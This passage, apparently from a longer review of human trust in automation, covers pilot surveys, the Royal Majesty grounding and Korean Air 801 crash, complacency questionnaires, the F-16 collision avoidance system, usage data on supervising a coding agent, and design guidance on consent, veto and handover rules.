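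Many pilots left the 757 during the study, mostly because of unpopular schedules. At least one left partly because of the automation, and several preferred older aircraft with a third crew member. Those who kept answering may therefore have liked automation more than those who stopped. This makes the group less representative of everyone who tried the aircraft, but it can't explain the changes in opinion, because the same 102 people gave both sets of answers.

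### Flying by hand to keep in practice

Many airline pilots switch off the autopilot because they worry about their skills fading. The pasteurizer experiments suggested that people use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, which implies that pilots with this worry would leave a trusted autopilot on. Lee and Moray's model has no term for the future value of practice, and their participants, who ran the plant for three days, had little reason to consider it.

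In the Australian survey, first officers were keener on flying by hand than captains were. Nearly all the pilots preferred flying by hand, yet 43% thought their skills had declined. The survey asked what pilots preferred, not how much they flew by hand, so this doesn't show that practice fails to help. The bureau also didn't test anyone's skills. Pilots on long flights may want to practise but get few chances.

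Pilots' concern about their skills may also depend on how new the aircraft are. In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Advanced Cockpit Technology In the Real World* (1991), Harry Orlady, a retired airline captain, describes two rounds of telephone interviews with pilots of highly automated aircraft who had sent confidential incident reports to NASA. In the first round, soon after these aircraft entered service, most pilots said it was harder to maintain manual skills on them than on other aircraft they had flown. Four years later, four out of five said it was no harder.

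The second round covered 92 pilots at 13 airlines, but about a third worked for the same one, so that airline's training and policies may have influenced the result. All the pilots had also reported an incident, which makes them an unusual sample. Their answers are still compatible with the Australian ones, because a pilot may feel out of practice without blaming the aircraft. Orlady noted that skills also fade on long non-stop flights and in other jobs that give pilots little time at the controls.

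### When an approach gets busy

Pilots often took work back from the computer when they were busiest, although advocates of adaptive automation wanted the computer to take on more at those times. Parasuraman and colleagues reported that when a change during the approach required reprogramming the flight management system, pilots usually turned the system off and flew the approach manually.

Some Continental pilots chose an intermediate level of automation. One described feeling overwhelmed when air traffic control changed the runway or route at the last minute. This pilot would switch to simpler autopilot settings, such as holding a selected heading, and update the computer when there was time. Another said that automation made navigation much easier in quiet conditions, but that a late change could increase the workload because the pilot had to choose among several ways to enter it.

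The Australian answers followed a similar pattern. Of the 758 pilots who wrote about workload, 447 said automation had reduced it and 148 said it had reduced some work and increased or rearranged the rest. Of those 148, 105 named a phase of flight, and 45% of the 105 said their workload had risen in emergencies or when plans changed.

These reports conflict with the assumption that an overloaded operator needs more automation. In most of the experiments, the computer already had the information it needed when it took over a task. But an airliner's computer can't follow a new clearance until someone enters it, and entering it may take longer than turning the aircraft by hand. An adaptive system that switched itself on would not solve this problem unless it also received the clearance directly.

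Company policy also affects these decisions. Delta Air Lines told pilots to disengage any automatic flight system that was not operating as expected, and Cathay Pacific told them to return to basic modes without stopping to analyse the problem. A pilot who overrides the autopilot may therefore be following instructions, regardless of how much they trust it.

Pilots also left the automation on but gave it false information. For example, a pilot might enter a speed of 240 knots to make the aircraft hold 250. Pilots used most of these workarounds during the descent and approach, often to meet a difficult instruction from air traffic control. A record of autopilot use would count this as reliance, even though the pilot had decided that correct information would produce the wrong result.

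### Pilots' attitudes to new forms of automation

According to William Rouse, whom Parasuraman and colleagues quote, some pilots ridiculed adaptive aiding in 1974 and 1975, but by 1987 pilots cautiously approved of it. Cockpit automation had become much more common in between, so the idea may have seemed less strange.

At Continental, familiarity seemed to have a similar effect. Before training on the 757, 39 of the 109 pilots who had never flown a glass cockpit were concerned about the reliability of some of the automation, compared with 5 of the 38 who had.

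However, Rouse gave a recollection rather than a survey. He didn't say how many pilots held each view or whether he spoke to the same people both times. The pilots were also judging a proposal, and people may like the idea of an aid that they would switch off in flight.

Pilots now in training have grown up with computers, and their instructors worry that they rely on automation too much. Bender and Hayden (2025) interviewed seven trainees and four instructors, all men aged 19 to 27, for *Investigating Young Pilots' Perception, Training, and Reliance on Automation*. The trainees felt ready to fly by hand when necessary, and six of the seven said they disconnected the automation when it gave them trouble. They found it overwhelming to program the computer while flying and talking to air traffic control, and some said their training in automation had been inconsistent.

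With only 11 people and no older pilots for comparison, the study can't show whether young pilots depend on automation more than earlier generations did, and it records only what trainees say they do. Experienced pilots sometimes find the same rule hard to follow. In an incident report in the 1999 issue from Flight Safety Foundation, a pilot making a first flight in a new wide-body aircraft tried three times to enter an altitude restriction into the flight management system. The captain then tried, and meanwhile nobody had started the descent. They eventually descended manually, and another aircraft passed 1,500 to 2,000 feet above them. The pilot resolved to fly first and program second in future.

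### A questionnaire on complacency

Researchers have also tried to identify people who are likely to monitor automation poorly. In 1993, Indramani Singh, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman published the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale. People rate how much they agree with statements about everyday automation, such as cash machines and medical equipment. A high score indicates strong confidence in automation and a willingness to depend on it.

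Singh and his co-authors used the word *potential* because they expected the attitude to lead to poor monitoring only in certain circumstances, such as when a person with a high score also had a heavy workload. That expectation fits the finding that people monitored well when they had no other task.

Researchers have found only a modest and inconsistent link between questionnaire scores and how well people monitor automation. Even a correlation of 0.3, which is respectable for this kind of questionnaire, would account for only 9% of the variation between people. That might be useful for comparing large groups, but an airline that used the scores to select pilots would make many mistakes. The questions are also only loosely related to the job, since someone can trust a cash machine and still check an autopilot carefully.

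A revised scale published by Stephanie Merritt and others in 2019 asks more directly about using automation to reduce workload and about how closely a person thinks the automation needs watching. These questions are closer to how people rely on automation, but the answers still depend on people knowing how they would act when busy.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with about 1,500 people on board. A 1997 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board describes the accident that followed.

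Less than an hour after departure, the cable to the ship's satellite navigation antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading without allowing for wind and current. It sounded a brief alarm and displayed a small code, which the officers did not notice. The autopilot kept steering by the estimated positions, so the ship drifted slowly off course while the bridge display showed it on its planned route.

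The officers regularly plotted the ship's position, but they took it from the same receiver. They did not compare it with the position from a separate radio navigation system on the bridge, which was working correctly.

On the second evening, the officer on watch saw a radar echo about where he expected the first buoy marking the route to Boston. He took it for that buoy, but the echo came from another one many miles to the west. The next officer didn't see the second buoy but told the captain that he had. Lookouts later reported unexpected lights and then discoloured water ahead. At 10:25 that night, about 34 hours after leaving Bermuda, the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles off course. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost business cost about $7 million.

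This is a fairly clear case of misuse. The officers had more than a day to compare two instruments on the same bridge, so Moray's objection that even a sensible operator misses some failures is weak here. If the ship drifted at a steady rate, it was about 6 miles off course after 12 hours, so even one comparison per watch would probably have exposed the fault. Each comparison would have taken an officer a minute or two.

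The officers' behaviour also resembles automation bias in the laboratory. They missed a problem that the equipment barely signalled, and then interpreted the radar echo to fit what the equipment showed. The investigators blamed the officers' overreliance, but also their training and the design of the bridge system. An officer who sees the ship on its planned route on every screen may think that several instruments agree, when they all use the same faulty position.

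Airline pilots have had similar trouble with displays. In another of the incident reports, an autopilot changed from following the planned route to holding a heading, and the crew did not notice. The pilot pointed out that a 20-mile error is hard to see on a map display set to cover 600 miles, whereas the needle on an older instrument would have swung fully to one side before the aircraft was 10 miles off course.

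### A warning system switched off at Guam

Korean Air Flight 801 crashed into a hill while approaching Guam on 6 August 1997, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. Air traffic controllers there had a computer system to warn them when an aircraft was dangerously low, but the US Federal Aviation Administration had disabled it over almost the whole area it covered because it had produced so many unnecessary warnings.

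The Boeing 747 arrived at night in rain. The radio signal that guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so the captain had to descend in steps, staying above a minimum height at each one, but he went too low too early. The National Transportation Safety Board calculated that the disabled system would have warned the controller about a minute before the crash, which would probably have left time to alert the crew.

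A separate device in the cockpit did warn the crew, announcing that the aircraft had reached the minimum height for the approach and then that it was descending too fast. The first officer answered that the descent rate was fine, but a few seconds later called for the crew to abandon the approach. The captain began to climb too late. The investigators estimated that the aircraft would probably have cleared the hill if he had begun a firm climb at the first announcement, 12 seconds before impact.

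The investigators mainly blamed the captain's poor handling of the approach and the other crew members' failure to challenge it. They listed the disabled warning system as a contributing factor. Disabling it was a case of disuse by the agency in charge of the equipment rather than by the controller on duty, who had no warning to respond to or ignore.

The agency's decision was understandable because alarms for rare dangers are mostly false, but disabling the system also removed the rare real warning. Adjusting it to ignore normal approaches to that airport might have prevented many of the false alarms while keeping the protection.

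### Why accidents cannot give rates

Suppose investigators examine ten groundings and find that in eight of them the officers had not checked their position against a second instrument. To judge how dangerous it is to skip this check, the investigators would also need to know how often officers skip it on voyages that end safely.

| Voyages out of a million on which officers don't check | Groundings without checks | Groundings with checks |
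|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 8 in 100,000 | 2 in 900,000 |
| 800,000 | 8 in 800,000 | 2 in 200,000 |

In the first case, a voyage without checks is 36 times as likely to end in a grounding as one with checks. In the second, the risk is one in 100,000 with or without checks. The accident reports would be identical in both cases, so researchers would need to observe ordinary voyages to tell the two cases apart.

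Accident reports also leave out the accidents that automation prevented. If a crew follows a correct warning and climbs away from a hill, there may be no investigation. The reports therefore make reliance on automation look worse than it is.

### Paper mills

Workplace studies can include ordinary days as well as failures. In *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), Shoshana Zuboff described paper mills where computers were replacing much of the hands-on work. Experienced workers had judged the pulp partly by its look, smell and feel. After the change, they had to judge it from numbers on a screen in a control room.

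Some operators rejected the automatic controllers, so the mills lost part of the benefit of installing them. This agrees with the pasteurizer experiments, in which people who were confident in their own control tended to work by hand. But the mill workers' confidence came from years on the job, while the students in the experiments had only just learned to run a simulated plant. The new system had also taken away the evidence the mill workers used to judge whether the process was going well.

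Zuboff observed and interviewed workers rather than comparing their error rates with the controllers'. Some workers may have been right to intervene, for example when they noticed something the sensors did not measure. Her study is better evidence of why people reject automation than of how often they are wrong to do so.

### A system that takes control from the pilot

Since 2014, the US Air Force has used an automatic ground collision avoidance system on many of its F-16 fighters. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. It acts without the pilot's consent, which a pilot who has fainted in a hard turn could not give.

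The Air Force's collision avoidance system acts only in immediate danger, the one case in which most designers of the late 1980s would have let automation act without the pilot's consent. Pilots have largely accepted it. Joseph Lyons and others studied its test pilots in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016). The pilots' trust depended on whether the system avoided stepping in unnecessarily, flew a recovery much like the one a pilot would choose, and had been shown to work reliably.

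The system avoids unnecessary interventions by waiting until almost the last moment. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a system that acted earlier would keep interrupting them. The delay also makes it easier for the pilot to agree that the system was right to act.

Lyons and others also surveyed 142 operational fighter pilots, and again found that trust depended on the pilot's own characteristics, on what they had learned about the system and on the situation. Nhut Ho and others interviewed F-16 pilots for a field study published in 2017. The pilots generally trusted the system but remained somewhat sceptical of it. Reports that the system had saved lives increased their trust, and they tended to blame faults on particular hardware rather than on the idea behind the system. They did not think a pilot's reputation suffered when the system had to step in.

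This partly conflicts with the experiments in which students refused help from an aid that was better than they were. The students were choosing whether their own answers or the aid's would count on every picture. An F-16 pilot gives up control for only a few seconds in an emergency and keeps the rest of the job, so accepting the system implies little about the pilot's own skill. The stakes were also very different, since the students risked losing cafeteria coupons.

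In the interviews, some pilots thought that a display showing how close they are to an automatic recovery could change how they fly. A pilot who used the display to judge how low to go would be relying on the system for something its designers did not intend. The interviews could not show how often that happens, and a pilot might not readily admit to it.

### Records of people using AI agents

Usage records don't depend on what people are willing to admit. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, analysed how people used Claude Code, its programming agent, which edits files and runs commands to complete a task. The user can approve each action or let the agent approve its own, and can interrupt it at any time.

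| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with all actions approved automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | about 5% | about 9% |

A turn here is the work the agent does between two consecutive user messages. As users gained experience, they gave the agent more freedom but also interrupted it more often. The added freedom agrees with the experiments in which trust grew with use, but the more frequent interruptions don't fit the simple idea that people watch automation less as they get used to it.

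The two changes may be connected. Users who approve every action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they have less need to interrupt than users who let the agent run and have to step in while it is working. Experienced users may therefore have changed how they supervise the agent without supervising it any more closely.

Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would produce more reasons to interrupt. People who found the agent unhelpful probably stopped using it early, so the experienced group may have been more willing to delegate from the start. Following the same people over time would help separate these explanations.

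The agent also stopped to ask questions, and on the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as users interrupted it. In the gauge-monitoring experiments, by contrast, people had to discover every failure themselves. A user who expects the agent to ask may reasonably pay less attention, but would then be likely to miss mistakes it makes without any sign of uncertainty.

Automatic approval is not necessarily misuse. A programmer may let the agent work alone and then test the result thoroughly, which can be a better use of time than reading every command. To calculate a detection rate like those in the gauge experiments, researchers would have to find every harmful action that users allowed, including those nobody has noticed.

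## Design guidance: what the findings imply for systems people accept

Usage records can show that people accept a system, but designers have two further goals. People should rely on the system only when doing so improves the result, and the person and machine together should do the job well. A system can meet one goal and fail another. Skitka's students accepted their aid and made fewer errors with it overall, yet they followed most of its wrong prompts. Pilots might accept a system that asks them to approve every action, but the requests could overload them in combat.

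### The principles of 1990

In their theory report, Parasuraman and colleagues criticised technology-centred design, in which engineers automate a function as soon as they have the means. They wanted designers to work out what information and control pilots need before considering what the technology can do. Four of their principles concern how the pilot and the automation work together:

- The pilot stays in charge of the automation.
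- The pilot consents to its actions wherever possible.
- The pilot always knows what it is doing.
- The system keeps the pilot's workload at the best level, which is not necessarily the lowest.

Early adaptive automation researchers wanted explicit rules for when tasks move between the pilot and the automation, so that pilots could anticipate the changes. Designers should consider the long-term effect on pilots' skills from the start, and missions should go at least as well with adaptive automation as without it.

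These principles rested on argument and experience with earlier automation, and they can conflict. For example, asking for consent keeps the pilot in charge but adds work at a busy moment. Parasuraman and colleagues made an exception for immediate danger. A footnote limits the exception to cases with "sufficient time" to get the pilot's acceptance, presumably a slip for "insufficient".

The general idea became known as human-centred automation, but people used the phrase loosely. Prinzel lists 19 meanings, including keeping the human in command and engineering the automation to reduce human error. A system that blocks a pilot's dangerous command would fit the second meaning but violate the first.

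### Thirteen guidelines from the Navy program

By 1993 the program had experimental results, and Morrison and two co-workers drew up 13 provisional guidelines. The table groups them by subject.

| Subject | Guideline | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of task | Automate the harder or less rewarding tasks, which pilots are most inclined to give up | Argument from an experiment on divided attention |
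| Choice of task | Even out the difficulty of the tasks so that pilots attend to all of them | Argument from the same experiment |
| Choice of task | Expect the clearest benefits in continuous tasks such as tracking | Experiment |
| Supervision | Expect poor monitoring of automated tasks that require diagnosis or knowledge of past events | Experiment |
| Supervision | Expect a tradeoff: automating such tasks helps the pilot's other work most but costs the most awareness | Experiments, partly inconclusive |
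| Dividing a task | Avoid splitting simple tasks, which raises workload and reduces awareness | Experiment, inconclusive on workload |
| Timing | Relatively short cycles do not harm manual skill | Experiment |
| Timing | The benefits of automating a task fade over long periods | Experiment |
| Timing | Periods of manual control restore monitoring | Experiment |
| Timing | Such periods help with any type of task, especially those that depend on past events | Experiment, extended by argument |
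| Variation | Vary how often significant events occur, to improve monitoring | Experiment |
| Training | Match the feedback in training to the way automation changes the task | Training research, reported without figures |
| Displays | Use direct manipulation displays to ease the return to manual control | Experiment |

The advice to automate harder tasks has the weakest support. In the experiment behind it, people tracked a target while sorting signals into two categories. When the researchers made the target move faster, people sorted better and tracked about as well as before. Morrison and his co-workers inferred that people had changed how they divided their effort between the tasks. The result doesn't show which tasks pilots would agree to give up. The guideline also refers to "implicit pilot consent", but assuming that a pilot would probably not object is different from getting the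 pilot's consent.

Some of the guidelines with experimental support are also broader than the results. The "relatively short" cycles lasted ten minutes, and the students who later switched every 15 seconds tracked worst just after taking over. The advice to vary significant events comes from an experiment where people monitored better when the software's reliability alternated. An airline would not make an engine monitor less reliable every ten minutes to keep pilots alert, so a designer would have to vary something the experiment did not test.

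Parts of the advice also conflict. Managing fuel is demanding, which is a reason to automate it, but people supervise it poorly once it is automated. A display of the computer's recent actions would reduce the conflict.

The guideline on training does not specify how to teach people to work with adaptive systems. Parasuraman and colleagues describe a 1989 experiment by Mane, Adams and Donchin which suggests that gradually increasing the difficulty does not help. People learning a complex computer task called Space Fortress did better if they first practised its important parts separately than if they practised the whole task from the start. Those who began with a slow version had trouble adjusting to full speed.

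### Who decides when automation takes over

The guidelines do not specify who should have final authority. Christopher Miller, an engineer, spent 17 years working on "associate" systems, which suggest plans, rearrange displays and sometimes operate equipment much as a capable crew member would. Miller and Dorneich (2006), in *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition*, estimate that more than 15 major programs in at least five countries spent at least $240 million on these systems. They believe pilots were often unwilling to use such a system in realistic settings unless they could control or at least override it. They also argue that a pilot who is responsible for an aircraft's actions must have final authority over them.

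Operators may also know when a switch would disrupt their work. In the yoked experiment, performance dropped less when participants chose when to use automation than when they followed someone else's choices. Operators who choose to switch know that the change is coming and whether they or the automation has the task afterward.

One argument for letting the machine decide is that people who need help may not ask for it. In the small fatigue study, students with large errors seldom used the optional automation late in the session. Asking for consent can also make automation "clumsy", Wiener's term for automation that lightens work in quiet periods and adds to it in busy ones. Lee and See recommend giving automation the final authority for some time-critical decisions.

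Much of the disagreement disappears when designers consider each decision separately. A change in who watches the fuel gauges can wait a few seconds, and the pilot can reverse it. If an aircraft is about to hit a hill, it must climb immediately, but a brief automatic climb usually does little harm if it was unnecessary. The hard cases are decisions that are both urgent and irreversible, such as whether to fire at an approaching aircraft that may be friendly.

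### Consent, veto, warning and prior agreement

Designers have several ways to share authority between the operator and the machine.

| Arrangement | What the operator must do at the time | If the operator does nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Approve the action | The system waits | Help may come too late |
| Veto | Cancel the action if it is wrong | The system acts | A busy operator may miss the chance to cancel |
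| Advance warning only | Prepare for the change | The system acts | The operator cannot stop a bad change |
| Prior agreement | Nothing | The system acts within agreed limits | The situation may differ from the one people planned for |

Consent and veto correspond to McDaniel's levels 6 and 7, and a designer can compare them by estimating the harm when the operator doesn't answer. Let *r* be the chance that the proposed action is right, *L* the harm from failing to take a right action, and *W* the harm from taking a wrong one. The average harm is *rL* with consent and (1 − *r*)*W* with a veto, so the veto is better when:

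*rL* > (1 − *r*)*W*

If the system's proposals are right 90% of the time, the veto is better unless a wrong action does more than nine times as much harm as a missed one. But the designer needs to know how often the proposals are right when operators don't answer. Those may be unusually confusing situations in which the system is also less accurate.

Agreeing in advance on what the system may do lets operators decide when they have time to think. In most associate programs, pilots authorised particular behaviours on the ground before the mission. But Miller and Dorneich found that people's first ideas about how they wanted to work with an associate often changed after even brief experience with a real one. Operators should therefore try the system before setting its limits, and be able to change them later. Some associates allowed such changes in flight. For example, a pilot who didn't intend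 to attack could in effect tell the system so and have it stop helping with the attack.

Miller and Dorneich also recommend telling operators about pending and completed changes and letting them quickly restore the previous display. An off switch alone is crude because it removes the useful functions along with the faulty one. An undo button is more precise but helps only with reversible actions.

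The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes the 1990 principles of authority and awareness but does not generally require consent to each action. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, override their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias.

### The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate

A US Army program tested whether helicopter pilots would accept a system that changed their displays without asking. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999) describes the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, which cost about $80 million. The system inferred the crew's current task from the mission plan, outside events and the crew's actions. It chose which pages and symbols to display, placed pop-up windows and adjusted the map. If an enemy appeared, for example, it might replace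 route markings with threat symbols and zoom in on the area.

Four crews of two pilots tested the associate in a simulator in early 1998, after each pilot had received about 25 hours of training. Each crew flew two long missions with the associate and two without it, using the same advanced sensors and equipment. They also flew 14 shorter tests.

The pilots' average workload rating was 46 with the associate and 57 without it, a statistically significant difference. They also rated their own effectiveness just over half a point higher with it on a five-point scale. Three of its four display functions met the program's target for usefulness. The pilots could switch off any of the functions, but all eight pilots left them all on during the long missions.

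Pilots accepted the associate even though it made mistakes. They said they had to correct it occasionally, and it sometimes switched to displays for responding to an enemy when they meant to fly on. Four small buttons showed the associate's estimate of the current mission phase and of the main tasks of the pilot, the copilot and the associate itself. Pilots could press the buttons to correct a wrong estimate, and most found them very useful. Miller suggests that the buttons and the system's predictability made pilots more tolerant of its errors. This is plausible, but no crew flew a version without the buttons for comparison.

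The results are evidence only of acceptance. The team had not analysed the performance data, and the ratings cannot show whether the crews fought better or noticed the associate's mistakes in time. The simulator also lacked the function that moved tasks between the crew and the computer, because the team was short of time and money. Pilots who let a computer rearrange their screens might still object if it took over their tasks.

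A system can infer what people are doing and still have its help rejected. Miller and Dorneich count Microsoft's Office Assistant, the "infamous" animated paper clip, as the most widely deployed associate system. Its goals and many of its methods resembled those of the military programs.

### Delegating by calling a play

Miller and his co-workers also developed Playbook, in which the operator decides what to do and the automation works out the details. The operator is like a sports coach calling a named play that the players already know and can adapt on the field. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) applies this idea to settings where one or a few people direct many vehicles.

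An operator might call a play for watching a bridge. The software could then choose an aircraft, plan its route and arrange a replacement when fuel runs low. The operator could leave all of that to the software or specify some of it, such as a minimum altitude. Miller and Parasuraman (2007) argue in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* that this flexibility requires a shared model of tasks, arranged from general goals down to detailed steps, so that people can delegate at whichever level suits them. They describe a prototype for planning uncrewed aircraft missions.

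In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested a simple delegation interface in three experiments. Participants directed up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against an equal number of opponents. They used automated plays, set the robots' routes by hand, or did both. Flexible delegation improved performance.

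Playbook settles part of the dispute over authority, because nothing starts until the operator calls for it and a single command can replace many small ones. It doesn't help an operator who is too tired or busy to call a play. A designer could let the system start a play by itself in situations the operator has approved in advance.

### Trust that matches the machine

Acceptance is a poor goal on its own because designers can raise it without improving the machine. Lee and See describe a 1999 study in which pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when the advice came with detailed pictures. They therefore advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust.

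A designer can show how well the automation has performed in different situations, reveal its intermediate results and explain what it is for. Training should cover how the automation works and how reliable it is expected to be. Displays can also convey reliability directly. In a 1996 experiment by Montgomery and Sorkin, the brightness of each source of information indicated how reliable it was, and participants gave more weight to the reliable sources.

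Lee and See suggest that a simpler aid may sometimes be better than a more capable one that people can't understand. Suppose one aid is right in 95 of 100 cases but gives no sign of when it might be wrong, so operators always follow it and make 5 errors. Another is right in only 90 cases but shows its evidence. If operators catch 7 of its 10 mistakes and wrongly reject one correct answer, they make 4 errors. They need time to look at the evidence, because they would make 10 errors if they always followed the second aid.

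People who leave an aid off never see it work well, so small differences in early trust can grow until two operators with nearly the same first impression use the same machine very differently. Early training and the first few uses therefore matter a great deal.

In 2008 John Lee described a cycle in which poor design and poor use make each other worse. Suppose operators miss failures because a display hides what the automation is doing, and managers blame the operators and automate more of the job. The operators then get less information and practice, and miss more failures. Lee and Seppelt likewise warn in *Human Factors in Automation Design* that automation changes the feedback operators receive, and that people's role becomes more important as automation becomes more powerful. Managers who find misuse or disuse should therefore examine the design before automating more of the job.

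### Example: handover rules for a fault-monitoring aid

Suppose an operator runs a chemical process by hand while an aid monitors the pumps and corrects routine faults. Most faults take several minutes to cause damage, but a burst seal can release toxic gas within seconds.

When the aid detects an emergency such as a burst seal, it closes the valve at once and then tells the operator. Operators and engineers agree on this rule beforehand, because there is no time to ask for consent and an unnecessary closure only loses some production. F-16 pilots have largely accepted a collision avoidance system that acts on similar terms.

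**Taking over routine monitoring.** The operator can hand pump monitoring to the aid at any time by pressing one button. If a workload index stays above 75 for a minute, the aid announces that it will take over in 15 seconds unless the operator refuses. It doesn't wait for the operator to agree, because overloaded people may not ask for help and an unneeded takeover does little harm. The aid takes over all the monitoring because splitting a simple task can leave operators unsure which faults they are responsible for.

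A low workload reading is not enough reason to return a task to the operator, because the aid may be keeping the reading low. Miller and Dorneich warn that a system that relies only on the operator's state could return work the operator can't manage. If monitoring the pumps adds 15 points to the reading, the aid keeps the task at 65, because returning it would raise the reading to 80, but can return it at 55, because the reading would rise only to 70.

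Before taking over, the operator gets two minutes' notice and a list of recent faults and corrections. The operator can postpone the return to manual control twice, by ten minutes each time. The Navy program's early results showed no clear difference between compulsory and optional returns, so this rule is based on reasoning, not on those results. Some choice may help operators accept the system, and the limit stops a tired operator from putting off the task for the whole shift.

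**Practice.** The Navy experiments suggest ten minutes of manual monitoring after every 40 minutes of automation, or 96 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the aid fails. In those experiments, a manual period raised the later detection rate by about 32 percentage points. If the full benefit lasted and the aid failed once a shift, catching each additional failure would take about five hours of manual monitoring. If the aid failed once a year in a plant with three shifts a day, it would take about 5,500 hours. The schedule makes sense only for an aid that fails often. With a very reliable aid, operators could practise occasionally to keep up their skills, and the plant would need another way to detect failures.

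To catch failures of the aid, a separate device compares the aid's readings with those of independent sensors. If they disagree, an alarm stays on until the operator responds. This design guards against what happened on the *Royal Majesty*, where the officers missed a brief alarm and then checked their position against the same faulty source.

The plant should test these rules against a simpler design in which the aid and the independent alarm are always on. It would record how often operators refuse or postpone a handover, whether they check the aid when it is likely to be wrong, and how much damage and lost production occur under each design. If the simpler design does just as well, the plant doesn't need the rules for moving routine monitoring back and forth.
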